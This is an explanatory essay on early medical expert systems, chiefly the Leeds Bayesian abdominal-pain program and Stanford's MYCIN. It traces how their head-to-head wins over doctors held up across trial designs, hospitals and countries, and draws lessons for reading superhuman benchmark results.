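# What early medical expert system trials teach about reading superhuman benchmark wins

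## Medical expert systems and how they were tested against doctors

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice about patients, usually a diagnosis or a treatment, by reasoning from knowledge that people have entered into it. Researchers in Britain and the United States began building such programs around 1970 and soon tested them against doctors on the same cases. Several programs scored higher than the doctors. But few came into routine use, and Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, conceded that few if any had an active role as consultants to physicians. Since 2024, language models (the kind of AI program behind chatbots) have outscored physicians on diagnostic cases in trials of much the same design, but only the older programs have a complete record of what happened after they outscored doctors.

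Definitions of expert systems from the 1980s used the human expert as the standard. Weiss and Kulikowski's definition, which appears in *Performing and managing expert system validation*, called for a computer model of expert reasoning that reaches the same conclusions as the expert. In *Research on Expert Systems* (1981), Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist whose group built the antibiotic adviser MYCIN, went further. He held that an expert system should be useful, perform at a high level and be transparent, meaning that someone who knows the subject can follow its reasoning. A program that only calculates probabilities would fail the transparency test. Holmes uses the term more loosely and counts one such program, built by de Dombal's group at Leeds to diagnose abdominal pain, as the first expert system in medicine. The looser definition suits a history of trials better because doctors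 were compared with all these programs in much the same way.

Designers learned to keep the medical knowledge, or knowledge base, separate from the general procedure that draws conclusions from it, so that an expert could correct an entry without rewriting the program. Filling a knowledge base was slow work. Buchanan cited an estimate by the AI researcher Donald Michie that builders added about two rules a week, once they had found and corrected the errors. At that pace most programs could cover only a small part of a field, and they contained very little information about where that part ended. This made them brittle, meaning that they failed sharply on inputs slightly outside what the builders had planned for or tested. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant* describes INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine, and states that nobody had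 successfully adapted a limited program to more general use.

Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, describe diagnosis as one of the first hard intellectual tasks proposed for AI, and one where success would benefit society. A working program could bring a specialist's knowledge to places that had no specialist. MYCIN's developers wrote in *The Problem of Evaluation* that a new technology would not be accepted in medicine without a rigorous demonstration, and they designed their trials largely because prospective users expected such a demonstration. Buchanan thought that programs would need their own equivalent of the rat studies and clinical trials that new drugs go through.

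### Rules, probabilities and scores

In a rule-based system, the knowledge base is a set of if-then rules. A rule might state that if a bacterium has a certain shape and takes up a certain stain, and the patient has a certain kind of infection, then there is fair evidence for a particular species. The program chains rules, using the conclusion of one as a condition of another, until it produces advice. Each rule can be read on its own, and a doctor who wonders why the program needs a fact can call up the rule that uses it. MYCIN was the best-known medical program of this type. Its builders represented uncertainty by attaching numbers, called certainty factors, to the rules. Szolovits and Pauker call this scheme idiosyncratic, and the builders had to revise it when it gave poor results.

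Other programs used Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Such a program starts with how common each disease is among similar patients, then adjusts for how often each disease produces this patient's findings. These probabilities can be estimated by counting past cases, which is an attraction of the method, but there can be too many to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, and no hospital has seen enough patients to count every combination for every disease. If the designers assume that the findings occur independently of one another within each disease, they need only twenty numbers per disease, but the assumption is often false (fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together). Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, gave this dilemma as a typical reason why researchers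 in medical AI had rejected Bayesian methods. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, considered the main practical limit to be the shortage of data for estimating the probabilities.

A program can also rank diseases by points that experts set by hand. For each disease, physicians grade on a short scale how strongly each finding points to the disease and how often the disease produces the finding. The program adds points for findings that fit, subtracts points for those that do not, and lists the diseases by their totals. INTERNIST-1 worked this way. Szolovits and Pauker describe its scores as crude and somewhat like log odds, a way of writing probabilities in which separate pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. The program can cover hundreds of diseases because this method does not require counting patients, but a total of 40, for example, has no precise meaning.

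### The choices in a head-to-head trial

In a head-to-head trial, a program and people answer the same cases, and judges score both in the same way. The result depends on how good the program is and on choices the designers make before the trial begins.

Designers of a trial can enrol every patient who comes to a hospital over some months, draw old records at random, or use published puzzles. Each source gives a different case mix, meaning the proportions of different diseases and of easy and hard cases. Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, points out a great merit of puzzles. Each clinicopathological conference in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (a teaching case in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis that pathology then reveals) comes with a biopsy, an autopsy or a laboratory test that settles the diagnosis. But such cases cannot show how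 a program performs in everyday practice, before anyone has the answer. For trials on live patients, Miller advises following undiagnosed patients for a long time and dropping those who still have no firm diagnosis at the end. This makes scoring cleaner, but it also removes some of the patients with whom a doctor would most have wanted help.

The test cases should also be new to the program. By 1973 MYCIN's team had run perhaps a hundred cases through it and revised the knowledge base whenever something went wrong, so a high score on those cases would have proved little.

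No program of that era could press on an abdomen or notice that a man looked grey. A doctor examined the patient and entered the findings in the program's fixed vocabulary, so the program's score partly reflected the doctor's skill. Written summaries can hamper people too. When MYCIN's developers asked specialists to judge its advice from typescripts of its questions, the specialists complained that they could not get a feel for the patients and wondered how the program could.

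The comparator is the people the program has to beat and the conditions they work under. Beating a student is easier than beating a professor. It matters just as much whether the doctors may open a textbook, phone a colleague or order another test, as they normally would. A trial with no comparator is hard to interpret. In two early evaluations, specialists approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. This disappointed its developers until a later trial graded infectious disease faculty by the same standard, and even they scored 70–80% at best. People may also behave differently when they are being tested. According to *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers*, clinicians who feel that a trial is assessing their personal skill sometimes return incomplete data.

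Testing a program also requires a standard for which answers are right. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) gives the usual definition of a reference standard: the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. Sometimes that is a later fact, such as what a surgeon finds during an operation, but sometimes it can only be what experts conclude from the information the program had. MYCIN's developers had a decent reason for choosing expert opinion. If the program recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then grows a rare fifth that no specialist would have expected, it seems odd to mark the advice as wrong.

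Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard, because experts will usually name a diagnosis even when the findings don't support one. Miller imagines a case with only fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. A panel might settle on Lyme disease and the person who wrote the case on lupus, when a truly expert answer would be that the findings do not establish any diagnosis. Experts also disagree with each other. In MYCIN's meningitis trial, two randomly chosen judges disagreed about four times in ten on whether a treatment was acceptable. That much disagreement pushes everyone's score towards the middle, which makes it hard to tell a good prescriber from a mediocre one. A tie between the program and specialists in such a trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they prescribe equally well.

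Scoring rules can also change the result. Doctors and diagnostic programs often give a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, and trial designers must decide whether the right disease has to be first or can appear anywhere on the list. If any position counts, a longer list scores higher. Most simple schemes also treat all errors alike, so missing a burst appendix counts the same as missing a stomach upset.

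Finally, the results may depend on whether judges know whose answer they are reading. MYCIN's developers suspected that specialists who knew they were grading a computer applied different and perhaps stricter criteria. One specialist objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) describes the earlier results as difficult to interpret, partly for this reason. The developers switched to a blinded design, in which judges saw the program's recommendations mixed with people's.

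### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

When the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has a given disease, a single percentage of correct answers doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A doctor whose patient has been flagged needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have it.

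Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If *p* is the proportion of patients who have it, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a program detects a disease with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its developers test it on a surgical ward where 40% of patients have the disease. A walk-in clinic then buys a copy, but only 2% of its patients have the disease.

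| | Surgical ward | Walk-in clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 360 | 18 |
| False alarms | 60 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 93% | 99.8% |
| Correct answers overall | 90% | 90% |

The program's overall accuracy is the same at the clinic as on the ward, but five in six of its alarms at the clinic are false. Telling every clinic patient that they were healthy would be right 98% of the time. The example also favors the program by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. Clinics see earlier and milder disease with fewer of the textbook signs, so sensitivity is likely to fall as well. A program that reasons by Bayes' theorem will start with the wrong prior probabilities for clinic patients if it still contains the ward's disease frequencies.

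### What a trial can measure

The tests described so far measured the program's own answers. A trial can instead measure the answers doctors give when using the program, what they do to patients (such as how often they operate), or what happens to those patients. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another. A doctor may ignore good advice, follow bad advice, or have already reached the same answer. A better diagnosis may lead to the same treatment. A better treatment may not show up in patients' outcomes because, as MYCIN's developers noted, some patients with severe infections die despite the best care and others recover on the wrong drug.

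Miller argues that the comparison that ultimately matters is between a user with the system and the same user without it, because the user, not the system, solves clinical problems. Wyatt and colleagues proposed that developers test a system first in the laboratory and then in the field, to find out whether anyone uses it and, if so, how it changes the process and outcome of care. MYCIN's developers listed nine steps from first design to general release, the fourth of which was a formal test of the program's decisions. By their account, only a few expert systems had got that far, and essentially none had been formally tested for whether the intended users would accept them. *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle*, an article on present-day health AI, follows the same general order, with early laboratory assessment of a system's advice. The later steps are expensive because a trial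 of patient outcomes needs many clinicians, many patients and long follow-up. Miller adds that matching doctors of similar ability across the two arms is hard work.

Most of the trials in which a program beat doctors measured only its answers. Such a program was superhuman only in the sense that it scored higher than the doctors in that test, on those cases and under those rules. What can we conclude from the higher score about how the program would do on other tasks and whether it would be safe to use on patients?

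## The Leeds abdominal pain program, 1971–1992

A patient who comes to hospital with sudden abdominal pain may need an operation within hours or may need nothing at all. If surgeons wait too long, an inflamed appendix can burst, but if they operate on every suspicious case, they cut open many people who have nothing to remove. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) gives typical figures of 25% for negative laparotomies (operations that open the abdomen and find nothing needing surgery) and 20% for perforated appendices where surgeons delay.

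Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, chose abdominal pain because it was common and seven diagnoses covered nearly all the patients. Doctors made the diagnosis mostly from the patient's story and a physical examination, and could record both on a form. They often then operated and saw what was wrong, so de Dombal's group could check the program's answers against surgical findings, which were more reliable than a panel's opinion.

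### How the program worked

For each of its seven diagnoses, the program stored how common the diagnosis was and how often patients with it had each finding. De Dombal's group got these numbers by counting, at first from the structured records of 600 patients. Given a new patient's findings *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each diagnosis *D*:

P(*D* | *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) = P(*D*) × P(*f*₁ | *D*) × … × P(*f*ₙ | *D*) / *S*

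Here P(*D*) is the share of all patients who have *D*, and P(*f* | *D*) is the share of patients with *D* who have the finding *f*. *S* is the sum of the products for all seven diagnoses, and dividing by it makes the seven probabilities add up to 100%. The multiplication is correct only if the findings are independent of one another within each disease.

Suppose a patient has pain in the lower right of her abdomen, has lost her appetite, and tenses her abdominal muscles when a doctor presses on them (guarding). The table below takes its shares of patients from the 1971 Leeds trial, but its percentages for the findings are invented. It omits the four rarer diagnoses to keep the sum short.

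| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients | 28% | 49% | 8.6% |
| Lower right pain | 75% | 30% | 5% |
| Loss of appetite | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Guarding | 70% | 15% | 40% |
| Product | 0.118 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Probability | 91% | 8% | 1% |

Non-specific pain, the label for pain with no identified cause, is initially the most likely diagnosis, but the three findings together raise the probability of appendicitis to 91%. If the doctor instead records no guarding, the same calculation gives 44% for appendicitis and 54% for non-specific pain, so the program's first choice changes. The program's diagnosis can therefore depend on whether the doctor at the bedside means the same thing by "guarding" as the doctors who filled in the original 600 records.

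According to Hasman's 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, de Dombal's group checked every item for differences between observers. They dropped the items that clinicians interpreted very differently and wrote precise definitions for the ones they kept.

The independence assumption seems to have done less harm than one might expect. Guarding and tenderness can both come from an irritated abdominal lining, so a program that multiplies their probabilities counts some of the evidence twice and becomes overconfident. But it can still rank the diagnoses correctly. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* compares several methods on 1,270 past cases of abdominal pain that doctors had suspected was gynecological. Methods that allowed for interactions between findings were not significantly more accurate than simple multiplication.

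The quality of the stored numbers mattered more. Counting patients was slow, and several researchers wanted to ask experienced doctors for estimates instead. De Dombal's group tested this on 472 patients by running the program once with the counted frequencies and once with clinicians' estimates. According to Hasman, the program did significantly worse with the estimates. The experts could recognize appendicitis but were not good at estimating how often patients with appendicitis lose their appetite. This casts doubt on any expert system whose builders get their numbers by interviewing experts.

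### The trial of 304 patients

From January 1 to December 1, 1971, the researchers tried to include every patient with acute abdominal pain admitted as an emergency to the professorial surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary. Pain had to be the main complaint and had to have started within the previous week. Patients had to come in through the receiving room, could enter the trial only once, and had to be able to give a medical history, which ruled out a two-week-old baby and an unconscious patient. Doctors also had to reach a final diagnosis, which excluded only one patient, whose appendicitis was still in doubt after an operation. These rules left 304 patients in the trial.

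Much more selection had happened before patients reached the ward. The doctors in the receiving room sent many people with abdominal pain home, and none of them entered the trial. So the trial tested the program on patients a doctor had already judged ill enough to admit.

A registrar (a surgeon partway through specialist training) examined each patient, and the researchers entered the registrar's first findings into the computer. They withheld the output from the surgical team so it could not influence treatment. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation. If no cause turned up and the patient recovered or had a negative laparotomy, the researchers recorded non-specific pain. They also put a few patients with minor conditions, such as urinary infections, in that category.

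| Source of diagnosis | Patients | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House surgeon (the most junior doctor) | 266 | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 304 | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 304 | 79.6% |
| Program's most probable diagnosis | 304 | 91.8% |

The program correctly diagnosed 279 patients and the senior clinicians 242. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The most common hard decision was telling appendicitis from non-specific pain, and the program was better at this than the senior clinicians. It identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis, while the clinicians identified 75. It wrongly put appendicitis first for 6 patients with non-specific pain, and the clinicians did so for 27. Fear of a burst appendix gives surgeons good reason to overdiagnose appendicitis, which could explain the clinicians' false alarms but not their missed cases. They classed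 6 patients with appendicitis as having non-specific pain, and those 6 waited more than eight hours for their operations.

The design favored the doctors in one respect. A senior clinician sometimes saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer, while the program had only the registrar's first findings. But the "most senior clinician" was usually a registrar. Most patients saw a house surgeon and a registrar, and the team called in a senior registrar or a consultant only occasionally, so the program was mainly beating surgeons in training. These trainees do not seem to have been bad at diagnosis, given that a surgeon who wrote a standard textbook on the acute abdomen put his own accuracy at about 70%.

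Because the registrars supplied the findings, the 91.8% measured their examinations and the program's arithmetic together. De Dombal's group made this clear by comparing the program to a stethoscope, which does not make a diagnosis on its own. They expected the program to be of practical value in only a small percentage of cases.

### Diseases that were not on the list

Eight of the 304 patients had conditions outside the program's seven diagnoses, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a perforated bowel cancer, so the program could not diagnose them correctly. The researchers counted all eight as failures, along with two patients whose findings they could not enter because the clinicians disagreed about them. Leaving out those ten patients would have raised the program's score to 94.9%. The researchers rejected that figure as unrealistic because a hospital can never be sure its next patient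 will have one of the listed diseases.

How common would unlisted diseases have to be before the senior clinicians came out ahead? De Dombal's group did not work this out, but their tables contain the necessary numbers. The senior clinicians were right about 241 of the 296 patients with listed diseases (81.4%) and 1 of the 8 with unlisted ones (12.5%). The program was right about 279 of the 296 (94.3%) and none of the 8. If a share *x* of patients have an unlisted disease and these rates stay the same, the two scores are equal when

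0.943 × (1 − *x*) = 0.814 × (1 − *x*) + 0.125 × *x*

which gives an *x* of about 0.51. On these figures, about half of all patients would need to have a disease that the program had never heard of.

This apparently huge margin of safety rests on only eight patients. If the clinicians had recognized four of them instead of one, the crossover would be 20%. A 95% confidence interval for a success rate of one in eight runs from under 1% to about 53%, which puts the crossover anywhere between roughly 20% and 98%. The eight were also unusual patients for a general surgical ward. In a department that saw ovarian cysts every week, the doctors would presumably recognize more of them, while the program would still recognize none.

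The calculation also assumes that the program would keep scoring 94.3% on the listed diseases wherever it went, which it did not.

### Loss of accuracy in other departments and countries

The program's first big drop in performance happened in the same hospital. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) reports on 1,196 patients who came to the emergency department of Leeds General Infirmary. Doctors there recorded their findings on a structured case sheet and made a diagnosis, and the program then made its own from the same data. The doctors were right 65.6% of the time and the program 65%, whereas on the surgical ward the program had led by 12 percentage points. The emergency department saw a much broader range of conditions than the ward did, and the program's database covered only general surgical ones.

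By 1976, a Danish group had published its experience of using the Leeds program on patients in Copenhagen. In a small study in rural Norway, a slightly modified version correctly diagnosed 53% of 77 patients, while the doctors correctly diagnosed 65%. The program could not classify 18% of the Norwegian patients, compared with 3% in Leeds, but diseases missing from its list explain only part of its lower accuracy. If all the unclassified patients counted as errors, the program correctly diagnosed roughly 65% of the rest, far below the 94% it had reached on listed diseases in Leeds.

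The most damaging figures came from a Scottish study, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989), which tested a program of the Leeds type and an amended version on 6,962 cases from three hospitals. The original was right in 48–59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and the amended version in 56–62%. Clinicians were right in 65% at all three. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Critics replied that the original program could not recognize gynecological or urological causes, that nobody had properly validated the amended one, and that doctors in the study had made poor use of the forms and the computer. These are reasonable objections to the study as a test of the best available program. They matter less for predicting how a program that did well elsewhere will perform in an ordinary hospital, where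 staff also fill in forms badly.

Hasman gives two reasons why a Bayesian program loses accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. General practitioners in different places refer different patients to hospital, so the diseases have different frequencies. Doctors in different places also use the same terms differently, which makes the likelihoods wrong too. Hasman adds that using the program could then become dangerous, and that doctors needed training before it worked well there.

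The worked example above can show the effect of disease frequencies alone. In the 1971 trial, 28% of the patients had appendicitis. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a study of eight English hospitals, reports 479 inflamed appendices among 4,075 patients before they began using the program, or about 12%. At three of those hospitals, about 63% of the patients had non-specific pain. Using 12% and 63% in the example, with everything else unchanged, lowers the patient's probability of appendicitis from 91% to 77%. This moderate change would not alter the program's first choice for this patient, but it would for patients with less clear signs. A hospital can correct the frequencies by counting its own patients for a few months, but correcting the likelihoods means starting the survey again.

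A longer list of diagnoses would leave fewer diseases unlisted, but when researchers in Germany applied the same method to 15 diagnoses, it was only 43–48% accurate. Some of that drop must come from the harder task, because a program has more ways to be wrong with 15 diagnoses than with 7. Hasman says that attempts to extend the Leeds program to dyspepsia and gynecological disorders also went badly, and de Dombal came to believe that such a program should deal with a single clinical problem where possible.

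Liu and colleagues later measured the loss across many programs and scoring systems for abdominal pain, including tools unrelated to Leeds. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a patient with the disease divided by the odds in a patient without it. This ratio was 8.2 times higher when researchers tested a tool at the site that had developed it than at an independent hospital (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 14.7). For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at the site that developed it has an odds ratio of 81. Dividing that by 8.2 gives about 10, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 76% each.

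The same analysis found that the ratio was three times higher (1.3 to 6.8) when developers evaluated their own tool than when outsiders did. Developers could produce this gap without cheating, because they know which findings to enter and how to word them, and they are there to help when a doctor gets stuck. A hospital that buys the tool will not have the developers there.

Liu and colleagues also found 13 studies that compared a tool directly with unaided doctors. On average, the tools' false-positive rate was clearly lower, at 0.62 times the doctors' rate. Their false-negative rate was 1.34 times the doctors', though the interval (0.93 to 1.93) is consistent with no difference. So the tools were useful for confirming appendicitis but not for ruling it out. In the 1971 trial, by contrast, the Leeds program had missed only one of 85 appendicitis cases, so someone who had read only that trial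 would have wrongly trusted the program to rule out appendicitis.

### Doctors who improved during the trial

De Dombal's group continued the Leeds trial until August 1972. In the 1974 report on 552 patients, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks put the program's accuracy at 91.5% and the senior clinicians' at 81.2%. By then they were more interested in the clinicians, whose diagnoses had improved markedly during the trial. The proportion of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and negative laparotomies also dropped sharply. After the trial closed, both figures moved back towards their old levels.

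These gains are hard to credit to the computer's superior diagnoses alone. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the doctors benefited from constant feedback on their own performance and from the discipline of communicating with a computer. Having to record whether a patient has guarding forces a doctor to check for it, and learning each week how many of the previous week's diagnoses were wrong probably makes the doctor more careful. The relapse after August 1972 fits this explanation, but it would fit equally well if the doctors had been relying on the program's advice. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it covered a single hospital and had no control group.

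### The study of eight hospitals

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop computers such as the Commodore PET and the Apple IIe, and it compared each new patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. Adams and colleagues installed it in eight English hospitals, from Sunderland to Brighton, and more than 250 doctors took part. They compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period before installation with 12,662 from a test period afterwards. Unlike the 1971 trial, this one mainly measured what doctors did when they had the program, rather than the program's own accuracy.

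| | Baseline | Test period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| First doctor made no diagnosis | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendices perforated before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious management errors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

A serious management error here means a decision that delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or otherwise put the patient's life at risk. Negative laparotomies also fell, from 313 a year to 174. Deaths fell by about a fifth, but there were few of them, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about a third of the time (*p* = 0.34).

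Part of the gain in the accuracy of first diagnoses came from doctors leaving the diagnosis blank far less often during the test period, because the researchers counted "no diagnosis" as an error. That alone could account for up to 12 of the 20 percentage points if every one of the extra diagnoses was right. They can't all have been, and Adams and colleagues report that firm but wrong diagnoses also became rarer. Still, asking junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis on a form will raise the score somewhat even if they know nothing new.

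The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Doctors had not run it on patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious, and including those patients raised its accuracy to just over 70%. That was more than 20 percentage points below its 1971 accuracy, and also below the accuracy of the surgical teams after investigation. Adams and colleagues attributed the lower figures in their study to its doctors being more junior than the registrars who had supplied the data for the original trial.

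Yet this study gave the best evidence that the program helped patients. The doctors who used it were the first to see each patient, and without it they had been right less than half the time. A program that is right 68% of the time can help them even if it is far from superhuman. In 1971 the program had easily beaten the senior clinicians, but nobody on the ward had been allowed to see its answers.

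The study's weak point is its before-and-after design. Something else may have changed between the two periods, and doctors who know that researchers are watching often work more carefully (the Hawthorne effect). The researchers argued that randomizing patients made no sense because the program was meant to educate doctors, who would carry what they learned over to patients in the control group. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out randomizing doctors or hospitals. De Dombal's group at Leeds also analyzed the data, so the study counts as a developers' evaluation, the kind in which Liu and colleagues found more flattering results.

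### Forms, feedback or the computer's advice

In hospitals that installed the program, the computer printed probabilities, but doctors also filled in a structured form for every patient, and in many hospitals someone later told them how often they had been right. If the forms produced most of the benefit, a hospital could get that much without the computer, for little more than the cost of printing the forms.

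Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the forms, the computer and performance feedback in four of their eight hospitals. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, which used the forms alone, the forms and the computer, the forms and feedback, or all three. Initial diagnostic accuracy was 45.7% at baseline. It rose to 56.7% with the forms alone and to 64.8% with the forms and the computer. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In a statistical analysis, the forms and the computer contributed roughly equally to the improvement.

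Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review published some months before the Scottish results, was much more critical of the evidence. Sutton argued that the trials were poorly designed, biased, selectively reported and statistically naive, and that the program was less accurate than clinicians. But Sutton accepted that patients had done better after hospitals introduced it, and attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to audit feedback. The review urged researchers to work on those and abandon the computer. Results from Bangour, a hospital in West Lothian, supported this view. The accuracy of initial diagnoses there rose from 55% to 77%, even though the computer's output arrived much too late to influence them.

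The forms can't account for all of the improvement, though. In hospitals that kept using them when the computer was unavailable, the rates of perforated appendices and negative laparotomies drifted back towards their old levels. This suggests the computer helped, either through its advice or by keeping doctors interested in filling in the forms properly.

A later trial made the second possibility look more likely. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, followed 12,506 patients at a London emergency department and on the surgical wards of a Yorkshire hospital. At different times the doctors had forms alone, forms with live computer advice, or forms with a computer teaching package that they used away from the patient. Forms with live advice worked better than forms alone, but forms with the teaching package worked at least as well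 as forms with live advice. This suggests that doctors who have learned from the teaching package don't need the computer's opinion on each patient.

In all of these comparisons, the groups of doctors may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues searched for randomized trials of how such tools affect care, they found only one that met their criteria. It covered 5,193 patients and assigned groups of doctors to either no decision tool or one of three combinations of support.

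| | No tool | Three kinds of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity of doctors' diagnoses | 28.4% | 42.4–47.9% |
| Specificity of doctors' diagnoses | 96.0% | 95.5–96.5% |
| Patients admitted to hospital | 42.8% | 34.2–38.5% |

The difference in admissions was statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not, despite its size. Patients of the same doctor are not independent tests of the program, so data from thousands of patients can provide much less information than they seem to. The trial found no evidence of a difference in perforated appendices or negative laparotomies, which had both improved greatly in the before-and-after studies. It does not rule one out either, because only a minority of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, and dividing them among four groups leaves few in each.

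In 1992, Wellwood, a surgeon who had worked on the eight-hospital study, and colleagues published an analysis of how the program improved care. They traced almost all of the benefit to better recognition of non-specific pain. This helps explain the fall in admissions, since a doctor who is confident that nothing serious is wrong can send the patient home. The program had become famous for a different achievement, identifying 84 of 85 cases of appendicitis.

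Forms probably produced around half of the improvement in diagnosis. The computer probably made a real contribution too, much of it by teaching, but a smaller one than its developers first thought. The evidence that the computer itself reduced the number of burst appendices is weak.

### What happened to the program

A few hospitals used the program routinely for years and reported lasting benefits, but most did not. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) studied seven health districts in northwest England that had introduced it on trial in 1987 after hearing good reports from elsewhere. After 12 months, only two still used it in routine care.

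Doctors' time was a bigger obstacle than price. Adams and colleagues put the hardware at £2,500 and the upkeep at £500 a year, and estimated savings many times larger from shorter stays and fewer operations. But according to Hasman, the desktop version took five minutes per patient, and a doctor might see 15 to 20 patients a day, so using it on all of them would have taken 75 to 100 minutes. Someone had to record the data on a form and then enter it into the computer. Even in the eight-hospital study, where the published usage rate was 75%, doctors operated the computer themselves for only 44.5% of the patients for whom the researchers had encouraged them to use it. Research assistants did most of the rest, and few hospitals had research assistants available after a trial ended.

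Doctors also saw little reason to consult the program. Hasman cites a study of a fracture-treatment program in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. Someone that confident is unlikely to spend five minutes checking. The Leeds program was most useful to inexperienced doctors who were wrong about half the time, but it could only help those who chose to consult it, and doctors usually don't know when they are wrong.

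Liu and colleagues found that doctors' use of such tools in emergency departments ranged from 10% to 77% across six studies. They also estimated that the Leeds system's paper data collection form was likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than its computer program. That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, but even a much smaller ratio would have given a hospital manager good reason to use the form without the computer.

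## MYCIN and ten cases of meningitis, 1979

The Stanford group behind MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, had no standard as firm as the surgical findings de Dombal's group used to check diagnoses. A doctor who suspects meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, has to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the cause. At that point several prescriptions may be reasonable, and specialists disagree about which is best. So the group had outside specialists blindly grade prescriptions from MYCIN and nine human prescribers, and MYCIN got the highest score.

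### From rules to a prescription

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) described a version of MYCIN with 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Rule 545, by the physician Victor Yu, is typical of the meningitis rules. It applies to patients more than ten days old who have bacterial meningitis, have not had neurosurgery, and had no organisms visible in their spinal fluid under the microscope. If such a patient caught the infection in hospital, the rule treats this as evidence for several bacteria, with a strength of 0.75 for *E. coli*, 0.5 for *Klebsiella* and 0.3 for *Staphylococcus*.

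MYCIN used backward chaining, starting from the conclusion it needed and looking for rules that could supply it. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session from June 1978 about a 34-year-old man treated at Stanford. The goal was a prescription, which one rule made depend on which organisms needed treatment. The program therefore looked up the rules that could identify an organism, including rule 545, and checked each rule's conditions in turn. Seven other rules led it to conclude that the infection was bacterial. It had to ask the doctor whether the man had caught the infection in hospital, which was question 35. If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering, the program would print rule 545 with the five conditions it had already established.

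Few rules could settle a question on their own. MYCIN therefore attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). To get it, the program took the certainty of the rule's weakest condition and multiplied it by the strength of the rule. In the 1978 session the certainty that the infection was bacterial stood at 0.98, so rule 545 gave *E. coli* 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735. When two rules bore on the same conclusion, with factors *x* and *y*, the program combined them like this:

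*x* + *y*(1 − *x*) if both were positive,

(*x* + *y*) / (1 − min(|*x*|, |*y*|)) if one was positive and the other negative.

MYCIN combined two negative factors the way it combined two positive ones, with the sign reversed. Under the first formula, each new piece of evidence removes a share of the remaining doubt. After rule 545, the remaining doubt about *E. coli* was 0.265. A second rule then raised the total to 0.93, which fits the formula if that rule also contributed 0.735 (0.735 + 0.735 × 0.265 ≈ 0.93).

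According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the second formula replaced an earlier one that added up the evidence for a conclusion, added up the evidence against it, and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the first total to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded anything at or below 0.2, so one such rule could cancel any amount of support. With the new formula, the same evidence comes to 0.995. Weak evidence still adds up too fast. Ten rules of strength 0.3 give a certainty of 0.97, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact about the patient. The developers left this flaw alone because it caused no serious trouble with infections.

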